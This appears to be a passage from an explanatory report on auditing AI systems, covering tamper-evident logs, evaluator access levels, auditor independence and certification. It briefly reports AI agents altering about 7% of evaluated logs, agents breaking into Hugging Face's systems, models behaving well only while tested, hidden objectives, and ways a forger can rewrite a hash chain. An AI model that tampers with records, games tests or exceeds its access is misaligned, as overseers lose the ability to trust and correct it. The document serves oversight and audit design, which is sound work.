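| Incident I-12 | 2 April | A surgical patient develops sepsis without a warning, and a nurse notices six hours late. The model's score was 0.41 and the alarm threshold 0.50. Two hand checks are missing from the ward chart. |
| Correction C-19 | 3 April | The surgical wards go back to version 4.1. |
| Test T-131 | 20 April | With a surgical threshold of 0.40, version 4.2 catches 45 of 50 cases (90%). Pass. |
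| Approval A-84 | 22 April | The committee approves the new threshold, citing T-131. |

An auditor can follow the identifiers from one record to the next and see that staff found the fault, a named person accepted it for a limited time and gave a reason, and a colleague objected. The safeguard in the waiver then failed because nurses skipped two checks. The auditor would probably conclude that the hospital followed its release rule, but that the rule lets a director rely on a safeguard without requiring anyone to verify it. A careful auditor would also notice that the retest doesn't include a count of false alarms. A lower threshold usually produces more of them, and the reason for accepting version 4.2 was to have fewer.

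In a variation of this example, the waiver is missing from the file, but the hospital still claims that every version that failed a required test had a signed waiver before going live. Zhao's verdicts show how much depends on the waiver register.

- Suppose an office outside the project team keeps the register, its numbers run without a gap, and no waiver in it covers version 4.2. The records then contradict the claim, and the hospital broke its own rule. One such case is enough, however tidy the rest of the file.
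- Suppose instead that the register jumps from W-30 to W-32, or that the hospital lost that week's entries when it changed software. The director may have signed a waiver that no longer exists, so the claim is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost record as a failure in its own right.

In either case, the auditor could not say that nobody had agreed to the risk, since the director might have done so by telephone. The gap also would not prove that the lack of a waiver harmed the patient. But without W-31, the two missing hand checks would seem like ordinary lapses on a busy ward, because no other record explains why they mattered.

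Supporting the claim takes more evidence than contradicting it. To support it, the auditor would have to match every release to its tests and waivers, starting from a list that the project team does not control, such as the IT department's log of software changes.

### Identifiers, timestamps and hash chains

Suppose W-31 turns up a week after the auditor asks for it, with "5 March" typed at the top. The hospital can make such a document believable by preparing in advance. It can give every record a unique identifier, so that gaps in the numbering are visible and other records can cite the document. It can have a computer add the time of saving, which is harder to fake than a typed date. It can also use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anybody edit or delete old ones. Staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry after it.

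A hash chain makes tampering detectable even if somebody gets round the storage rules. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from both the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems use a method such as SHA-256, but a toy rule can illustrate the principle. Each letter is scored by its place in the alphabet, from 1 for A to 26 for Z. To get an entry's fingerprint, the computer adds up the letter scores, adds three times the previous fingerprint (zero for the first entry), and keeps the last three digits.

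| Entry | Sum of letters | Three times the previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test failed | 101 | 0 | 101 |
| 2. Waiver signed | 136 | 303 | 439 |
| 3. Release approved | 162 | 1,317 | 479 (from 1,479) |

If somebody changes the first entry to "Test passed", its letters add up to 128, which does not match the stored fingerprint of 101. The forger can correct that fingerprint, but then the second entry should come to 520 instead of 439. Correcting the second entry breaks the third. Deleting the waiver fails in the same way, because the approval would then follow directly on the test and come to 465 instead of 479. (The toy rule is much too weak for real use, since many texts have the same total. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.)

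A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, producing a consistent chain that ends in 722. An auditor can detect the forgery only by knowing from another source that the chain should end in 479. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. It also notes that a shortened chain still verifies, so if the third entry is removed, the first two look like a complete log. An outside party therefore needs to hold both the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. The hospital could send both to its regulator every night. The regulator would learn nothing about any patient, but the hospital could no longer secretly rewrite entries logged before the latest submission.

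Logging events so that changes can be detected takes negligible computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per event for a small logging tool, which detected every change in 2,000 randomised trials.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry is true or that every event was recorded. If an engineer had typed "Test passed" on 3 March, the chain would have started at 128 and every later check would have succeeded. If the director had never written the waiver, the log would have run from 101 straight to 465 and still passed every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal because it protects only the events that reach the recorder.

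### Comparing a log with a second record

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, make this gap more serious because the software that runs an agent usually writes the only account of what the agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. They then made one such framework write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half, and the framework's hash chain verified all 28 records.

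Records can also lose content by accident. A widely used program, run unmodified, left some of the model's requests out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. AI agents may also interfere with records. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the logs they evaluated (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

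In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing a record with a second one revealed alterations far more reliably than careful reading did. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered copies. One of the better AI readers flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. In one set of runs, the researchers kept a separate log outside the agent's software. Comparing this log with the records being checked exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

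A hospital probably already has second records like these. If the warning model's log lists 40 alarms in a week and the paging system delivered 43, somebody has to explain the other three. The comparison is only useful if different people control the two records, and it can't reveal anything missing from both.

### Internal audit functions

Someone should check the records before a regulator asks for them. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers set up an internal audit function, as banks and listed companies do. This team checks governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines.

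The team could audit the model, the surrounding systems and governance. For the model, it would ask whether tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should. For the surrounding systems, it would examine access controls, logging and incident response. For governance, it would check who may approve or halt a release, and whether those people had the right information. Governance audits cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest because committees change more slowly than models. They can also give false comfort. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had left known security holes open. Gomez and colleagues therefore want governance audits combined with tests of whether the controls work.

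They favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Employees can examine the most sensitive material without taking it off the premises, but a company with an all-internal team appears to be auditing itself. Full outsourcing looks more independent and is quick to set up, but outsiders know less about how the company works, and some audit firms also sell it consulting. A company can change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

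High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Frontier developers may change too much in that time, so the proposal adds automatic checks of items such as access logs, and six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. More frequent full audits would take safety staff away from their work.

Nobody has yet tested this design at a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December 2025, that outside assurance at these companies extended beyond narrow technical matters to their governance. An internal team could fill some of that gap and leave better records for outsiders.

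### Early testing of a third-party assurance tool

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a method that outsiders could use to assess many kinds of AI system. It has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a project, a list of interview questions for each role, a grid for grading the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template for the report. The grid covers both how people did the work and the results. One of the four possible overall grades is for cases where the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This stops an organisation from getting a passable grade by withholding its files.

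The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The firm had already shut the tool down. The other, still in testing, was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people, including three who would use the tool. They also showed the method to six experts from financial services, the car industry and a nonprofit.

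The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. A manager of the document tool said the firm had built it out of eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. A designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool was affecting people but had no way to find out.

Most of the experts thought the method was sound and easy to learn, but one found it too general and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. An in-house lawyer at a car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Some non-technical staff struggled with the questions, and one doubted that people who need housing would understand them at all.

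These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers applied their own method and found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that helped to fund the work. A more important limitation for records is that the pilots collected no data, performance results or documents, although the method calls for them. The pilots show that structured interviews can uncover problems in a project, but they did not test whether an outsider could confirm those problems from the files.

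### Proposals for disclosing internal use

Records matter most where outsiders have no other evidence. When a company sells a model, customers and researchers can see how it behaves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that use inside the company gives outsiders no such evidence, and that laws differ on whether they cover internal use. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use but does not specify what facts the summaries should contain.

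Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill in the details. They concentrate on models that do sensitive work inside the developer, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, whether or not the public can also use them. Their full list covers these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. If a company will answer only four questions, they would ask these:

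- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process for its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is particularly useful because its answer is a number that an auditor could recalculate from the records of code changes. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. It would publish a general account and give sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators.

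Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models. They did not estimate this cost. They also concede that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them. A company could understate its risks, but regulators could later hold the written report against it.

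### Why files are often incomplete

Few organisations could assemble the hospital's file today, because its parts are kept in different places. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out which version gave the advice and who approved it, investigators would have to search experiment databases, software logs, configuration files and email threads. This would be much easier if every team used the same identifiers. A supplier that holds some of the records could provide a signed reference to each document and a fingerprint of it, without revealing the contents. An auditor who later obtained the document could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the same one.

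Other records disappear through routine deletion. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company had purged the relevant conversations under its normal retention rules before anybody investigated the incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. The legal minimum may not help much, since the EU allows some logs to be deleted after six months.

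Storing the records can be cheap. A hospital that scored 500 patients every 15 minutes would produce about 17.5 million scores a year, which would fit on a phone at a kilobyte each. Searching and protecting the records costs more. A score is hard to interpret without the patient's test results, and keeping those creates another store of confidential data that someone could steal. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging dates, versions and fingerprints by default, with links to fuller records under stricter access controls. They also warn that detailed logs can turn into surveillance of staff.

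Outside access can also tempt people to write less down. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to disclose may discourage a company from examining itself closely, because it would have to reveal what it found. A data scientist who expects a regulator to read the minutes may raise an objection in private instead. Confidential reviews would reduce this fear but would also somewhat weaken public accountability. Writing a great deal to protect oneself is also a problem. Caputo describes a revision of an American air-quality standard that took three years and a 200-page preamble to change a single number.

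How auditors treat gaps will affect what organisations record. If a missing waiver only means that auditors can't decide whether a claim is true, a hospital that expects the waiver to look bad is better off not keeping it. A regulator can remove that advantage by penalising a required record simply for being missing, and by treating a frank record of a failed test more leniently than a missing test record.

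## Deciding how much access an audit needs

How much an auditor needs to see depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In the example of the hospital's warning model, an auditor looking for missing waivers needs the hospital's files but not the model's weights. An auditor checking whether the model misses more cases of sepsis in older patients needs patient records and a way to run the model on them.

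It makes sense to define the claim being audited before deciding how much access the audit needs. Once the claim is precise enough to check, the auditor works out what evidence would disprove it and who holds that evidence. If the auditor only has to catch honest mistakes, the request can be modest, because a sample of records will often reveal them. Catching deliberate concealment requires more evidence, including some from sources the company does not control. The auditor should also ask for more if a wrong answer could do a lot of harm.

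If a company instead offers a fixed package, such as two weeks of queries, the auditor can answer only the questions that package allows. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. An auditor might find the public chatbot well controlled while staff use an internal version with far wider permissions. Or the public interface might be secure while the weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy the model and run it without its safeguards. Findings can also go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the system a new tool, even if the model stays the same.

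### Three levels of access for evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. To fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for evaluators who test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack.

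At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators query the model before its release. They also get versions saved during training, a version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, and the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". They can switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The company tells them which hazardous topics the training data covered and gives them the model's standing instructions and a summary of its own test results. Evaluators have at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find only the obvious dangers, which may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.

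AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects its words, and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it by sampling answers alone, but log-probabilities could reveal it in a single query. The company also describes its testing methods in detail. This level might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.

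AL3 adds white-box access, including access to the model's activations. It also adds a breakdown of the training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests, and the company's rules on which employees can access the model. Evaluators have more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think this level of access would probably give the most accurate results, and suggest it for models that show a large jump in ability and whose release depends on the findings.

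The Code recognises three standards of appropriate practice, and the proposal matches one level to each: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. On this reading, signatories must provide at least AL1. Charnock and colleagues admit that others could read the Code differently, and that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply with it. They also had to judge current practice from public information.

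Companies have often given evaluators much less time than any of the levels would allow. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a week or less. AL3 is also largely untried, since as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. The evidence that white-box access reveals more comes from models whose weights are public.

A company can mix the levels, for example by offering deeper model access to make up for a short deadline. But more of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has read all the documentation.

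### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company, then work out how much access each level of confidence requires. Each of these AI Assurance Levels (AALs) includes the access required by the levels below it. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What auditors see | What a clean result supports | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
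|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through queries; its safeguards in outline; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | The audited system has no glaring problems | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said it did | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
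| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; anything else the auditors ask to examine | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company; hardware; sites, at short notice | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

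An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release rules. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size by accounting for the company's computing power. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, several teams would work independently, and the audit could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

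AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI because it is achievable now. It matches the best current practice and provides some evidence beyond the company's self-assessment, though some other industries would not call work this limited an audit. Its main weakness is that auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it.

Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at that level rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and confirm that the company has deployed the model they tested. "Most advanced" might mean any company that, within the past year, had a system no more than three months behind the best. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but hoped that early investment could make both possible in 2027.

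AL2 and AAL-2 have similar names but are not interchangeable, because Charnock and colleagues' AL levels do not cover approvals or interviews. The assurance levels (AAL) are therefore more useful to anyone interested in governance records.

### Security risks and industry practice

Companies also need to know what could go wrong with each kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. Google supported the project, and the authors consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Some ratings from the paper's matrix are below, with a dash where it gives none.

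| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

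Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and queries and test results as among the least risky. But even queries carry a high risk that someone will bypass the safeguards, since that often takes only a cleverly worded prompt. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. They did not consider access by regulators. Their matrix of ratings also has no row for minutes, release approvals or interviews, so a company could not cite it as a reason to withhold them.

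The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a more cautious view of access. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors, with access depending on the purpose of the assessment. Assessors confirming a company's own results may need its methods, its results and enough access to repeat some tests. Those testing the model with independent methods usually need more time with it. Others provide expertise the company lacks, such as in biosecurity. This fits the idea of starting from the question an audit must answer, but developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them.

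These sources disagree about the minimum access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues include a version of the model without safety training at their lowest access level. The Forum says that such a version "may potentially be helpful" and that a representative one may be enough. It would also give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights, whereas auditors at AAL-3 would see both. The sources differ partly because the Forum's report does not cover auditing in general or compliance with regulation.

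Fine-tuning is also disputed. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they say is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues count it as changing a model's internals, their riskiest category. They disagree less than it seems, because Hurel and colleagues' matrix rates what access could make possible, while Charnock and colleagues assume that safeguards are in place. Fine-tuning an isolated copy cannot corrupt the model that customers use, but it may still give the evaluator a dangerous model to query.

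Access labels can mislead even when papers share them. Hurel and colleagues adopt the names AL1 to AL3 but move the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the standing instructions) from AL1 to AL2. A company that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold both and still claim to have kept its promise. Brundage and colleagues allow AAL-1 auditors to see the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which the other two papers treat as a deeper form of access. A contract should list the items an auditor will get instead of citing a level.

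### Three audits compared

The table works out the access for three different questions. The times are rough estimates, and a badly kept archive could easily double them.

| | Discrimination in a hiring tool | Whether a release followed company policy | Whether a general model misbehaves covertly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to test | The tool recommends equally qualified men and women equally often | The model passed every required test, or had a signed waiver, before its release | The model does not deceive its overseers or hide its abilities |
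| Records | Past applicants' scores and outcomes, with their sex; cut-off scores; version history | The policy in force at the time; test results, approvals, waivers and objections; minutes; a deployment log that another team keeps | Logs of the model's work inside the company; alerts and incident reports; training data and methods; transcripts of internal tests |
| Model access | Black-box, with enough queries for thousands of paired CVs | None, except a way to confirm that the released model is the one staff tested | White-box if possible; at least the raw chain of thought, versions without safeguards, and fine-tuning |
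| Interviews | Recruiters who use the scores; an engineer at the supplier | Those who ran the tests, approved the release or objected, each interviewed alone | Safety and security staff; engineers who use the model every day |
| Time | Three to six weeks | Four to eight weeks | Several months, then regular checks |
| Computing power | A laptop, plus the cost of the queries | Almost none, unless the auditor repeats some tests | A large budget for long test runs, fine-tuning and analysis of activations |

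The hiring audit needs little access to the model because unequal treatment shows up in its outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that data and computing power mattered more than model access for a fairness audit, while access mattered more for detecting lies and manipulated answers. The auditor still needs the applicants' records, because a test with invented CVs cannot show what recruiters did with the real scores.

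If the test reveals a gap, the auditor may want to know why it exists, and deeper access becomes more useful. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a method that uses a model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each input, to find which features influence a decision most. An auditor could use it to check whether the tool was relying on an applicant's sex.

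The harder problem may be getting the supplier to cooperate, since the employer who commissions the audit often doesn't own the tool. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI built into larger systems, found that only a quarter of the audits discussed the supplier's involvement. An employer should agree on the auditor's access with the supplier when it buys the tool, while it still has some bargaining power.

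The release audit needs the least technology but depends most on the company's honesty about its files. An AAL-1 audit would be too shallow because it cannot reveal gaps between documents and practice. The auditor needs the decision records and interviews that come with AAL-2 but not most of the technical access, so a full AAL-2 audit would cost far more than necessary.

The strongest argument for giving auditors deep access is that a model may misbehave covertly. A model that detects signs of a test may behave well only until the test ends, and Tlaie and Farrell argue that black-box evaluation mostly amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". The evidence that deeper access solves this problem is mixed. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only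 query the model did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

Access to the model alone would not be enough for an audit, because much of the risk depends on what permissions the model has inside the company and who monitors it. For this reason, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators access like an employee's.

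### When more access stops helping

Cost is one objection to asking for access to everything, even though an auditor can always ignore what turns out to be useless. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, but it might put a small firm that makes hiring software out of business. Companies also have to assign staff to set up and supervise the access.

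More access also increases the chance of a leak. Hurel and colleagues stress the risks from stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an audit ends, which can make almost any kind of access more dangerous. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An auditor of a hiring system who asks for the model's weights takes on these risks for little benefit.

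Even with a manageable number of documents, an auditor may be unable to use all the material provided. Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and an auditor who cannot interpret a model's activations gains nothing from access to them. Some evidence is also easier to find outside the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

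More access is not always better, but a company can abuse that argument. If it chooses both the question and the access, it can pick a narrow question and truthfully say that the auditor has everything needed to answer it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had to keep to seven questions fixed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

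Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. An audit can then begin with modest access, provided the contract lets the auditor ask for more when the records conflict and publicly report any refusal.

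## Choosing auditors who are competent and independent

A contract that lets an auditor ask for more records helps only if the auditor knows which records to ask for and is willing to report a refusal. Both depend a good deal on who picks and pays the auditor.

### Who selects the auditor, and who pays

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its own auditor. This costs the public nothing and lets the company find an auditor who understands its business, but it also lets the company find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues consider it necessary but insufficient for the fee to be the same whatever the audit finds. Even with such a fee, an honest auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

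They also propose that a lead auditor own no shares in the audited company and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Many people who understand frontier AI hold such shares, so a total ban might leave too few auditors. They further propose that audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned more from Enron in 2000 for other services than for the audit.

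Audit firms should also avoid relying on any one client for much of their income. In other fields, the limit is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each, so AI may need a looser limit.

Alternatively, someone other than the company can choose the auditor. For example, the EU's AI Office can already appoint outside auditors to help with its inspections.

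### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator to test a different way of hiring auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper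 audit cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years, starting in 2009. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
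- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

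The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had a sample of these factories re-checked too, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at the factories they had not been able to choose. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

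Factories under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. Part of the difference was due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

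The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because an honest report posed little risk to a factory that was slightly over. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

### How far the result carries over to AI

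Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Higher pay alone was probably not enough. They estimated that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change.

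The lesson about incentives should apply to AI, because an auditor of hiring software wants repeat business just as much as an auditor of dye factories does. The trial also shows that certification and rotation may not be enough, since Gujarat had both.

Re-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. Two engineers can measure the same wastewater ten days apart and compare their results with a legal limit, whereas two competent, honest teams might disagree about whether a model deceives its overseers. Re-checks would work better for narrower claims, such as whether a hiring tool recommends men and women equally often or whether a release had a signed waiver. For broader claims, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reach the same conclusions.

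Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, but frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators, with different specialities. Random assignment could send experts on deception by AI models to check a company's safeguards against people using its models to make biological weapons.

The factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. A more honest audit of an AI company may change little if nobody can act on it. The trial is therefore a better guide to auditing hiring tools and other common products where a regulator can impose real penalties than to auditing frontier models under voluntary pledges.

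### METR and Accenture

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, relies on donations and takes no payment from companies for its assessments, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. A company therefore can't pressure METR by withholding fees, but it can still decide whether METR gets access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, describe an implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them future access. METR has also described how its relationships with companies shaped one of its pilots.

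Anthropic has chosen a much larger and more commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture. It announced in September that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the testing of models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

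Anthropic will pay for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Brundage and colleagues had wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026.

Accenture would easily pass a test based on its share of income from one client. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, less than 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. The more serious conflict is that a damaging report on Anthropic's Claude models could hurt Accenture's own sales. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture is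 also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.

The evaluators' findings still have value. Accenture can survive losing a client more easily than a small nonprofit can survive losing access. But readers of Accenture's reports should know about the sales partnership, and Anthropic's case would be stronger if someone outside both companies could re-check a sample of the work.

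### The skills an audit team needs

Independence is of little use if the auditor doesn't understand the system. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role without one. A team in which nobody has trained a large model, for example, will struggle to judge whether a training log is incomplete.

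The right mix of expertise depends on the system. An auditor of the hospital's sepsis model needs a statistician and a clinician who can tell whether the patient records identify sepsis correctly. Auditing a hiring tool requires knowledge of employment law. For a frontier model, Brundage and colleagues want expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists in areas such as biological weapons.

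Few organisations have all of this, so one proposal is for a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and hire other firms for parts of it. An accounting firm could examine the approvals and incident logs while a specialist laboratory tests the model. The lead auditor might, however, contribute only its good reputation while a subcontractor does all the work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, as it seems to have done in financial auditing.

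### Accreditation and the ISO certificates

Customers usually can't judge an auditor's competence, so they rely on accreditation, in which an outside body checks the auditor. The most established system for AI uses two international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against the first standard, including how competent their auditors must be. It builds on general rules that forbid certification firms from selling advice on management systems. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certification firms.

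An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a check at least once a year. It shows that an accredited auditor sampled the organisation's records, interviewed staff and found the required processes in place. A certified organisation has to document its risk assessments, audit itself and follow up on faults, so anybody who wants governance records is more likely to find useful ones there.

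The certificate provides very little information about any particular model, because the standard has no pass mark for accuracy, bias or dangerous abilities. The hospital with the sepsis model could hold a certificate despite the failed test on surgical wards, because its staff recorded the fault and obtained a waiver, which is roughly the process a management system is meant to ensure. Certificates also have a stated scope, so a company may have certified one product or division but not the one a customer cares about.

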